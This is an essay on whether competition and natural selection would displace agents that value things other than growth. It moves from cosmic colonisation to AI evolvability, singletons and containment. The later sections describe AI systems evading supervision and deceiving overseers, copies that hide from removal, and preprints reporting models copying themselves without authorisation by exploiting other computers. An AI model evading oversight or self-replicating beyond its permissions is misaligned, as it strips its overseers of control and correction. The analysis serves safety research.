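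*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how agents that value something other than spreading might be displaced. Bostrom imagined human minds that run as software, copy themselves and compete for work. People today spend a lot of time on humour, art, games, sport and love, and he suggests that some of these activities help people succeed by displaying their qualities to others. Software minds might have easier ways to prove their abilities. The activities would then bring no advantage, and minds that gave them up for work would multiply faster. In his other scenario, minds hand one task after another to specialised programs that do it better, until the economy is still highly productive but nobody in it is conscious.

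A small sacrifice causes displacement if it continues long enough. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn a return of 10% per period. One reinvests all of it. The other spends 5% of each period's return on a library, which it values for its own sake, and reinvests the rest. The first agent's resources grow by 10% per period and the second's by 9.5%.

| Periods | Library builder's share of the total |
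|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 29% |
| 500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The library builder still gets richer, and after 100 periods it has about 8,700 times what it started with. But if both agents need something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, the rival can outbid the library builder for a growing share of it.

### Colonists selected for speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), considers a case where the scarce resource is unclaimed territory. Colonists spread from star to star by launching "seeds", small craft that can build a new colony. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system, so it goes to whichever seed arrives first. Hanson also assumes that colonists differ in what they value, that each colony decides for itself, and that the race has lasted a long time.

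The average number of new colonies that a colony founds at the edge of settled space is

*R*/(*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has gathered by the launch date, after paying for a launch site, *C* is what each seed uses, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a colony gathers 1,000 units, each seed uses 2 and one seed in 500 survives, it founds one new colony on average. Staying longer increases *R* but delays the next step. Faster seeds use more resources and may be more likely to fail. Hanson shows that the frontier eventually moves at the highest average speed at which this number is still at least one. Colonists who do anything slower are no longer at the frontier.

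Suppose one group stays 100 years at each star and then flies 10 light-years to the next at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes another 100 years. A second group does the same but stays five extra years at each star to build a library. In 200,000 years the first group advances 10,000 light-years and the second about 9,756. The library builders are about 24 stars behind, and where the two groups expand in the same direction, the builders will find the good sites taken.

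In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes frontier life as hard, with almost no luxuries, though he thinks the colonists could still be happy. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. This is a modest claim, and he supports it mainly by reasoning about how a race to colonize would unfold.

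The result also depends on the number of steps. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that each journey in Hanson's model is short, so selection has many generations to act on. Seeds that could cross very long distances would need few generations. If the library builders flew the whole 10,000 light-years in one journey, their five-year delay would leave them only half a light-year behind.

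### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, responded to the displacement argument in 2012 by comparing two civilisations that begin to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at almost full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then create the happy lives.

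Their probes would have to carry an instruction to do this. But a probe that can build factories around a distant star already carries a vast amount of information, so Shulman guessed that the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, which is far less than the effect of chance differences in the spacing of stars.

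Even this handicap would eventually decide an endless race, but Shulman argued that the race must end because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Hanson replied that the plan could work for colonists who first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought self-control would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human being.

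In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies the argument to agents in general. He points out that almost any agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself now. If one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself, the first will secure its share of resources before making people happy, either by competing for them or by joining with others to stop its rival. Otherwise, the second would take everything.

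In the library example, suppose a patient builder reinvests everything for 1,000 periods. It keeps its full share throughout. If it then spends all it has on its library, it spends about 90 times as much as the impatient builder's past spending and remaining resources combined.

Nature seems to offer no example of such an agent, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so evolution has made them spread by giving them more immediate drives. Human parents also can't choose their children's values, which limits anyone's ability to carry out a plan over many generations. Both explanations are plausible, and they make biology a poor guide to agents that plan and copy themselves accurately.

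Human organisations can plan, and the evidence from them is less favourable to the reply. Christiano observes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. A charitable foundation that lasts for generations has to keep hiring, and its new staff gradually pull it towards the values of the people available for hire. Christiano expects machines to be better at both planning and passing on their values, but this is a prediction about agents that don't yet exist.

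### Selection for patience

Even if the reply works, selection still acts on how soon agents want to spend. Suppose three agents each start with a third of the resources.

| Agent | Share at the start | Share after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only to grow | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| Wants a library, reinvests everything for now | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| Wants a library, spends 5% of each return | 33.3% | 0.5% |

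The first two agents want different things but behave identically, so selection cannot favor one over the other. Selection has nearly eliminated the third agent because that agent was impatient. Christiano accepts this and thinks selection for patience is one of the more predictable features of the future. He expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who today care what happens then. He is fairly hopeful about the result, because he thinks people's long-term preferences resemble their moral views more than their selfish wishes.

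The table also shows a problem for this hope. Agents that want a library held two thirds of the resources at the start and only half at the end, although selection did not act on that wish directly. Their share fell because half of them were also impatient. Any goal that tends to accompany impatience will decline in the same way. Concern for people who are alive now may be such a goal, because nobody can help them a thousand years later.

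Whether an agent is displaced then depends on whether its spending grows with its resources. Suppose an agent looks after a fixed number of people and spends on them each period what the impatient builder spent in its first period. At a 10% return, it could fund this forever by setting aside 5% of its initial resources. Its share falls from 50% to about 49% and then stays there. The impatient builder started with the same spending but increased it as it grew richer, and its share fell almost to zero. A patient agent can therefore spend some resources on kindness now without being displaced, as long as it doesn't commit a fixed fraction of everything it will ever earn.

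### Strategy-stealing

Christiano later named the central idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The term comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts a player, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

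Christiano assumes that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gives it a similar amount of "flexible influence". An AI is unaligned if its goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve, and influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for. Under this assumption, if people with well-behaved AI systems started with 99% of the world's resources, they could expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

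Christiano treats the assumption as a premise for other arguments, without claiming that it is true, and looks for ways it could fail. People may not know how to make a powerful AI pursue their goals, in which case they can't copy what an unaligned AI does. Human bodies are fragile, so people have to protect themselves in ways a program doesn't. An unaligned AI may also be more persuasive, or more willing to take reckless risks. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that people may hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, and it will then use them for whatever it values.

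In the same discussion, Christiano argued that if people care mostly about the near future, their short-term spending might give unaligned AI systems an advantage only once, after which strategy-stealing would work as before. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that losing once could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The figures support Dai. If people start with half of all resources, spend nine tenths of their share on themselves, and then become perfectly patient, their share falls to about 9% and stays there, so they are never displaced but others control most of the future.

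### Goals that can't copy the winning strategy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most developed recent answer in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. He assumes that people know how to make AI systems pursue the goals they are given, and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage. He distinguishes the labour an agent does from the values that direct it. He thinks that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but that an AI could compete on a person's behalf as hard as any rival and give that person the proceeds.

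Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that discussions of competition often confuse. One is waste, as in an arms race, where both sides would prefer fewer weapons and would gain from an agreement they could keep. The other is that one side's values may put it at a disadvantage even without such waste. An agreement may not help then, because the side with the advantage has no reason to accept a limit.

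An agent can be at a disadvantage because it restricts the means it uses. If it won't lie, steal or break the law, it can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. Postponing its rewards doesn't help. The strict contractors in the earlier example could have been perfectly patient and still lost, because they obeyed the law while they competed. An agent that decides to break the law now and restore lawfulness later no longer holds the rule "never break the law". Similarly, if the most competitive strategy causes great suffering, an agent that wants to prevent suffering can't use it without causing what it wants to prevent.

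A further difficulty comes from what Carlsmith calls Locusts, agents that want to consume resources. Even an AI that wants only to make paper clips needs some resources left at the end, but a Locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wants to use galaxies would rather not burn them. It could bargain with the paper-clip maker to stop the waste, but a Locust would have little reason to agree because it enjoys the waste.

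How much this matters depends on how many galaxies remain unclaimed. Suppose that burning one galaxy wins an agent 1% of those still unclaimed. With 10,000 unclaimed, the agent would gain 100 galaxies, so even an agent that wants to use galaxies would burn one. With 50 unclaimed, it would gain only half a galaxy, so it would stop, while the Locust would continue. On these figures, the two strategies differ only near the end, when little is left to win. Shulman made the same point about timing. The loss would be larger if burning gave a lasting increase in speed, or if the early burning used up most of what the agent hoped to enjoy.

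Carlsmith admits that Locusts are a convenient example, because he could choose the value system that would cause the most trouble. Most goals are unlike the Locusts'. He still thinks there is pressure toward values like theirs, since an agent that begins to value growth for its own sake may gain a competitive advantage.

### Whether the goal lasts through the wait

The patient library builder has to keep wanting a library for 1,000 periods without building one. Selection doesn't help preserve that desire, because a patient agent that loses interest in libraries keeps reinvesting as before.

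Suppose that in each generation one successor in a thousand comes to value growth for its own sake, and that none changes back. After 1,000 generations, only 37% of the descendants still want a library. The lineage is as large as it would be if they all did, so someone who checked only its resources would not notice the change in values.

Displacement could also be faster than this if wanting growth for its own sake is more efficient. An agent that wants a library has to work out why it should keep expanding, protect its goal from damage and check that its successors share it. If agents without the library goal grow 0.1% faster per generation, they go from 1% of the population to half in about 4,600 generations. If the difference is Shulman's one part in a trillion, the same shift takes about 4.6 trillion generations.

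Shulman has a good argument that accidental change can be very rare, since computers can correct copying errors. Error correction protects the text of a goal, but it doesn't stop an agent from revising the goal on purpose, or the agent's successors from coming to interpret the same words differently. An agent that prevented all such change might lose the ability to learn that its goal was mistaken. Carlsmith also raises this worry, and wants to avoid both harmful drift and a world in which values can never improve.

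Long competition could also change what an agent values. Agents learn from experience, so a lineage that has spent a thousand generations bargaining, hiding and fighting will have trained itself to do those things. If agents store their preferences in the same trained network as their skills, as current language models do, training the skills may also alter the preferences. Shulman and Christiano mostly treat an agent's goal as separate from its skills, so their argument is strongest for agents built that way.

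### When the waiting can end

A patient agent also has to know when to stop waiting. At a return of 10% per period, it gains on average by delaying its library another period unless the chance of losing everything in that period is above about 9%. If the return stayed at 10% and the risk stayed below that level, waiting would look better in every period, and the agent would never build the library. Either growth has to slow at some point, or the agent needs a date after which it will spend regardless.

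Shulman's shrinking supply of reachable galaxies provides such a point, because growth must slow when nothing is left to claim. But the agent also has to keep what it has claimed. Hanson assumes in his later essay that a colony with some time to develop can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If so, the agent might use a tenth of its resources for defence and nine tenths for its library. If attack is easier than defence, rivals that never stop growing can take the resources of any agent that starts using them for what it values.

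Nobody knows whether defence will have the advantage in space, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him it will. One commenter on his talk puts the chance at about 80%, because things in space are far apart and take a long time to reach, so whoever arrives first can defend a system with few resources. The commenter acknowledges that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. An agreement with Locusts to reduce weapons would probably fail, because they have no other use for the resources it would save.

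On Earth, the waiting might never end, because there is no frontier beyond which competition stops. A company's agent that plans to serve the public once it has beaten its rivals will face new rivals every year, and so will always have the same reason to wait. The plan may have no effect on what the agent does unless something limits the competition, such as a singleton (a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge).

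If nobody can ever stop competing, the world will look much as it would if everyone wanted only to grow. Some writers think such a world might still contain things worth having. Carlsmith notes that a successful Locust must be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and that any mind that intelligent may also be conscious, though he considers this an open question. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that human values came from evolution under scarcity, so competition can create values as well as remove them.

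This is true of human history, but the conditions may not recur. People evolved curiosity and friendship because creatures with limited foresight did better if they enjoyed exploring and cared about their friends. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* replies that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when to explore or cooperate, and so get the benefits of curiosity or friendship without having either. Competition would then preserve the behaviour as long as it was useful, but the values behind it could disappear.

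### Escaped or obeyed

While it waits, a patient agent does only what selection favours. It grows, chooses successors and treats rivals as a pure spreader would, so nobody could tell the two apart from records of their behaviour. But selection has not determined what the agent will eventually do with its resources. If it keeps its goal and one day spends freely, its lineage will have independence of outcome in what it uses its resources for, though not in how it acquired them. If it never does, it will differ from a pure spreader only in its intentions.

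A population of such agents would also keep its original mix of goals, apart from chance and drift. Suppose that one agent in a hundred wants only to spread and the other 99 want different things but are willing to wait. All their lineages grow equally fast, so Harris's theorem about takeover doesn't apply, and the spreader still has 1% of the resources when the competition ends. The other 99% goes to whatever the other agents wanted, such as libraries or happy people. If those 99 agents instead spend 5% of each return, the spreader holds half of everything after about 1,000 periods.

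## What would stop selection from acting

Selection keeps acting while an agent waits for competition to end. A more direct escape would be to remove one of the things selection needs: a population, variation, heredity, and differences in fitness.

Selection has little effect on a trait if copies hardly differ or grow at almost the same rate. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains this with the Price equation, by which selection changes a trait only as far as the trait covaries with relative fitness. In both cases the covariance is close to zero. To produce anything complex, selection also needs traits to persist over many generations and new individuals to keep replacing a large part of the population. Some people think selection can't be stopped. The computer scientist Perry Metzger compared stopping it to "trying to get rid of gravitation", because limited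 resources and several competitors that pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky's conditions concern how strong that pressure is.

### Copying without errors

Yudkowsky's example is a nanodevice, a molecule-sized machine that builds copies of itself. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole decrypted text. A device that received a damaged copy of the instructions could then not build slightly different offspring.

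Software can get similar protection from a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from a file. After copying the file, the program recalculates the number from the copy and discards the copy if the two numbers differ. A 256-bit checksum has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.16 × 10^77. If a randomly corrupted file is equally likely to produce any of them, its chance of passing the check is about 1 in 10^77. If the world's computers made 10^20 corrupted copies every second for 30 billion years, they would make about 10^38 in total, and the chance that even one passed would be about 1 in 10^39.

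In practice the weak point is the hardware. A fault might cause the program to skip the check, or damage the file before the program calculates the first checksum, so that the damaged version gets a valid checksum. If this happened once in 10^15 copies, a longer checksum would not lower that rate, but comparing several independently stored originals would.

A device can also pass on faults that are not in its instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Freitas and Merkle, describes a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint is unchanged. Yudkowsky calls such faults prions, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. He expects them to have little effect on growth. In his example, a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and one with a lucky fault needs one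 fewer carbon atom and takes 999.99999 seconds. The faulty devices would need about 660 million doublings, or 21,000 years, to go from 1% of the population to half. But a population that started with one device would use up every atom in the visible universe in fewer than 270 doublings. After that, new devices could only replace worn-out ones, and generations would pass slowly.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that one step of selection can be enough. Suppose a circuit has stopped each of a trillion devices from copying itself, and the circuit fails in one device. If that device and its offspring keep doubling, they outnumber the others after 40 doublings. Yudkowsky's argument is about complex adaptations, which take many steps, but a disaster might need only one. A checksum would prevent this if the checked instructions included the rule for stopping, but not if the fault were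 a prion.

### Changes made on purpose

Error correction prevents accidental changes but not chosen ones. When an agent edits its own code, it calculates a new checksum for the new version, and the copying program then protects the edit as well as it protected the original. An agent that keeps improving itself therefore keeps producing variants, and accurate copying makes them more heritable.

The agent could stop improving itself, like Harris's locked copies, but it would then lose the ability that was supposed to free it from selection. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for controlling self-replicating machines in space, shows how many restrictions it can take to prevent improvement. It combines error-correcting codes with fixed neural weights, so that the machines cannot learn as they work, and it stops them from transmitting to each other. Humans would also control the supply of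 sodium, chlorine and certain metals that the machines need. Such machines would probably not evolve much, but they are very different from an agent that redesigns itself.

A compromise is to fix the aims and let the methods vary. Suppose ten thousand lineages carry the same checked statement of their aims but each designs its own methods. Selection cannot change the aims, however unequally the lineages grow, because a trait that doesn't vary can't covary with growth. This route is more promising than ending variation altogether, since the demanding sense of escape is about aims. It fails if even one lineage has different aims and grows faster.

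Agents can also fail to preserve an aim even if its wording never changes. Suppose that every agent has the aim "serve the customer well", but half of them are lenient in judging whether they have done so, which saves work and lets their numbers grow 2% faster per generation. After 232 generations, 99% of the agents will be lenient.

A developer can use digital signatures to control the changes an agent chooses to make to itself. The hardware runs a new version only if it carries a valid signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. This works if the developer reviews every version and keeps the key safe. It does not help an agent that wants to control its own variation, because an agent with the key could sign any change. Whoever holds the key must still judge which changes are good, and that judgement is much less reliable than a checksum.

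### The argument from hardware

Some writers on AI risk argue that no fully autonomous AI, meaning one that maintains itself without people, could stop variation, even if it had no rivals. Its chips, sensors and power stations wear out, so it has to keep replacing them, and no two replacements are microscopically identical. It also has to keep learning, because its surroundings change. On this view, even a single AI is a population of parts and pieces of code, some of which last longer or spread further than others. Ruling out selection would mean assuming that no variant ever has even a slight advantage.

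Proponents also argue that no controller could correct all the harmful variants. When a stored file is damaged, the controller can compare it with the original. A learned change has no original, and whether it does harm may depend on situations that have not come up yet. Selection can act on a variant that nobody understands, as long as the variant affects its own survival. The proponents compare this to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside the cats. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite but cannot stop it. The proponents conclude that the AI would gradually create conditions that suit machines and kill people, within a few hundred years at most.

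The weakest step in the argument is from showing that a variant has some advantage to showing that the advantage is large enough to matter. The table shows how long a variant would take to go from 1% to 99% of a population, for hardware that the AI replaces every five years and for software that it copies every hour.

| Advantage per generation | Generations | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
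| 10% | 96 | 480 years | 4 days |
| 1% | 924 | 4,600 years | 38 days |
| One part in a billion | 9.2 billion | 46 billion years | 1 million years |

The Sun has roughly 5 billion years left, which is too little time for tiny advantages in hardware to matter, though larger advantages in learned code could still matter. The proponents have not calculated a rate for such an AI. They point to the exponential growth of energy use over the past thousand years, which is a separate reason for worry and not evidence about the strength of selection.

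Selection also depends on whether useful differences get copied. Yudkowsky illustrates this with stars. A star that burns longer than its neighbours is more likely to be visible tonight, but later stars do not inherit whatever made it last. Similarly, a chip with a helpful impurity may outlast the others, but the factory makes the next chip from the same blueprint. The impurity spreads only if the factory copies it, for instance because the chip affects how the factory works. The argument for selection is therefore more convincing for code that spreads from machine to machine than for the machines themselves.

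Critics also reply that an AI could keep a fixed core and let only the parts around it change. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a computer can work reliably even if its components sometimes fail, as long as they do not fail too often. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong between repairs. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in a hundred million. The core could store its aims this way and supervise everything else, much as an immune system watches for infected cells.

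Keeping the core fixed answers the worry that the controller would drift, but not the worry about learned changes. The core would have to judge code that it did not write and that might be more complex than it is, and missing one runaway variant would be enough for it to fail. Selection need not be strong inside a single AI, as the critics say, but the proponents are right that copying bits accurately does not rule it out.

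### Copies that don't resemble their originals

Selection also loses its effect when heredity is poor. Yudkowsky gives the example of firms, which compete, go bankrupt and sometimes found new firms. Much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who cannot divide themselves among its offshoots. If the offshoots no longer resemble the original firm after four generations, the effects of any earlier selection are gone.

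The effect is large even when the resemblance fades slowly. Suppose selection raises a trait by one unit each generation, but offspring inherit only half of their parents' distance from the original average. The trait never gets more than two units above where it started, whereas with perfect heredity it would rise 100 units in 100 generations. Yudkowsky concludes that the complicated features of firms come mainly from human planning, and that bankruptcy explains only a little of what we see. Alchian would add that firms also imitate each other, so a good practice can spread even if a firm's offshoots do not resemble it.

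Poor heredity is not much use to an agent that wants to preserve its own aims, because its successors would lose them too. It would be more useful to someone trying to limit a population of other people's agents. For example, a regulator could require developers to retrain systems from a reviewed starting point instead of building each version on the last. This would remove whatever earlier versions had picked up, including improvements.

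### A single decision-maker

Selection among lineages ends if one agent controls them all. Bostrom's answer to the displacement he described was a singleton, which could be a world government, a dominant AI or a lasting alliance that enforces its own rules. A singleton has to be able to stop any lineage from growing at the others' expense, but it doesn't have to own everything.

Small gaps in a singleton's control would matter. Suppose it runs all but one in a million of the world's computers and keeps the number it runs constant. If outsiders can double their share of the machines every year, they catch up in 20 years. The singleton therefore has to watch chip factories and power supplies as well as existing computers. If its subjects can leave for other stars, it also has to control departures, because it may never catch a fast spacecraft that left years ago.

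Selection can also continue among the singleton's parts. Suppose it consists of 1,000 departments and sets their budgets by the results they report. If one department exaggerates and its budget grows 5% a year faster than the others', it will have half of the total after about 142 years. The singleton could change the budget rule at any time, which nobody can do in an open market, but it would first have to notice the exaggeration. An AI that ran millions of copies of itself would have the same problem much sooner, unless it distributed work and resources in a way that gave its copies nothing to gain by spreading.

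If the singleton won a long and ruthless competition, selection has probably already shaped its aims. A group that formed a singleton early, by agreement, would have a better chance of keeping aims that do not help it to spread.

The drawback of a singleton is that nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population with a wrong evaluator recovers only because some agents do not follow it, and a singleton might remove exactly those agents. People who disliked its aims could not move to a rival or vote for one. This risk applies whether the singleton is an AI or a small group of people with obedient AI systems. A singleton could let groups with different standards coexist and limit how fast each one grows, which would preserve some criticism without letting growth determine the outcome. But it would have to choose this arrangement, and nobody could hold it to that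 choice.

### Equal growth by agreement

Rivals can coexist without selection between them if they all grow at the same rate. Suppose a hundred agents, each with the same amount of computing power, agree not to expand, but one cheats and grows by 10% a month. After eight months it has slightly more than twice its permitted amount, and after 49 months it has more than the other 99 combined. Inspectors who can detect a doubling therefore have about three and a half years to act before the cheater outgrows the rest combined. If it could double every day, it would do so within a week.

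Patient agents have a reason to accept such an agreement, since they lose nothing when all of them grow equally, but agents that value growth itself lack that reason. Even under the agreement, selection can still act within each agent's allotment, where copies may compete for machines.

Partial equality only slows selection. In the earlier example of two locked lineages that copy themselves once a day, a tax that cut the fitter one's advantage from 2% to 0.2% would lengthen its takeover from about 15 months to more than 12 years. The extra time could be valuable if people used it to decide what to do.

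### Breeders and ecosystems

People could also decide how many copies each system gets. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call this the breeder scenario in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In this scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that no human controls. Systems that persist, spread and obtain resources become common, whether or not anybody wanted them.

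The breeder scenario matches what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, in which selection still acts but people control it. The ecosystem scenario corresponds to what they call going feral.

More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a small ecosystem of self-replicating programs. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how these programs competed for memory and processing time without any goal set by a person. Some became parasites that left out part of the copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then exploited the parasites. Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve in software that has no intentions. However, its programs varied through random changes, so it is weaker evidence about agents that plan.

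Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeders of AI may lose control even if they start with full control. They argue that people have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may reduce the advantage that lets humans stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that domestication made animals easier to control over thousands of years, but selection for intelligence would make AI better at deceiving people.

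Selection can improve systems' ability to evade supervision even if nobody selects for deception. Suppose that a developer keeps the best tenth of its candidate systems on a test of problem-solving. If the scores follow a bell curve, these systems average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Their average ability to evade supervision stays the same if it is unrelated to problem-solving, but if the correlation between the two is 0.3, it rises by about half a standard deviation in one round, provided that successors inherit both abilities.

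Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone produces a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about general-purpose agents. A chess program gets better only at chess, while an agent that gets better at programming and persuasion also becomes better able to evade supervision. It might not want to, but the breeder would have less protection if it did.

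Breeders also have to rely on what they can see. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points out that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so rare failures may go unnoticed. Suppose a new version fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the system a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

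### When containment is imperfect

If some systems began to reproduce without permission, trying to remove them could make them harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a billion copies of a program are spreading, and a thousand of them have a variant that helps them hide. A security team searches once a month and removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. Between searches, each surviving copy becomes ten.

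| Searches | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 million | 25,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 625,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 billion |

After four searches, the team has removed more than 99.9% of the original number and would probably think it had succeeded. But 86% of the remaining copies are hidden ones, whose number grows fivefold each month. If no copies had been able to hide, either at the start or later, the same searches would have almost wiped them out within nine months. Containment therefore works best early, before there are many variants.

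Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate but doubts it would be catastrophic. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Defenders would also have obedient AI to help them. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey, though he concedes that early humans wiped out several species of large animals. He replies that those animals were not intelligent, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. His view depends on the defenders' AI staying loyal and about as capable as the feral AI.

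The two sides also disagree about whether it matters that there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because different users select for different things. Even if the developer selects for obedience, a platform may favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may favour whatever gets past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred in different directions without coordinating, and he thinks this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

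Boudry is right that having many breeders is different from having none. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might be able to leave an owner who dislikes it by copying itself onto someone else's computer. The more easily systems can find new users without anyone's approval, the more their ability to find users will affect which ones become common.

Designers could keep all robot reproduction in one place. *Robot Evolution* proposes centres that build and test every new robot, limit how many are built each day and can shut down the whole process. Software is harder to restrict because any sufficiently powerful computer can copy it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose instead that people approve every deployment, review the modules that developers add to models and routinely run tests that make deception a disadvantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three want human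 control over reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. This would protect against selection for systems that evade control, but whoever held such control would have much of a singleton's power and would likewise lack outside correction.

### How much change and copying AI systems now do themselves

AI systems now make many of the changes to AI, but people still control most of the copying. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents produce their own variation, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such techniques are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. But Boudry points out that people chose the tests that determine which agents have offspring.

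The same is broadly true of commercial development, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI still needs human help to develop its successors. People can therefore reject a change at several points, although a reviewer who approves thousands of edits a day may have little influence on any of them.

Evidence about copying is more mixed. According to The Brighter Side of News, *Evolvable AI* states that no known agent is capable of full self-replication and that AI still depends on people for maintenance. Researchers can test parts of this ability, such as obtaining resources or deploying a copy, with RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute. A few months later, Müller and colleagues cited two preprints as evidence that the danger was closer. One reports that AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and the other that language models copied themselves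 without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

These statements can be consistent, because making a copy is only part of surviving without people. A copy also needs a computer that keeps running, so someone has to pay for the computer or fail to notice that the copy is using it. To evolve, the copy must produce further copies that inherit its changes. The preprints are evidence of self-copying under experimental conditions, and Müller and colleagues say that this is not yet a result of evolution. They still want regulation now, because they think the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is.

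*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. The paper proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers both a model and the whole system around it. Such an assessment could record how many copies an agent can start without approval, how long they keep running if nobody pays for them, and whether they inherit changes that no person has reviewed. Selection would have almost nothing to act on if an agent could start only one copy, which stopped after an hour and inherited nothing new. If the agent could start thousands of copies that earned their own computing time and passed on every edit, people would no longer control which agents reproduce, as breeders do.
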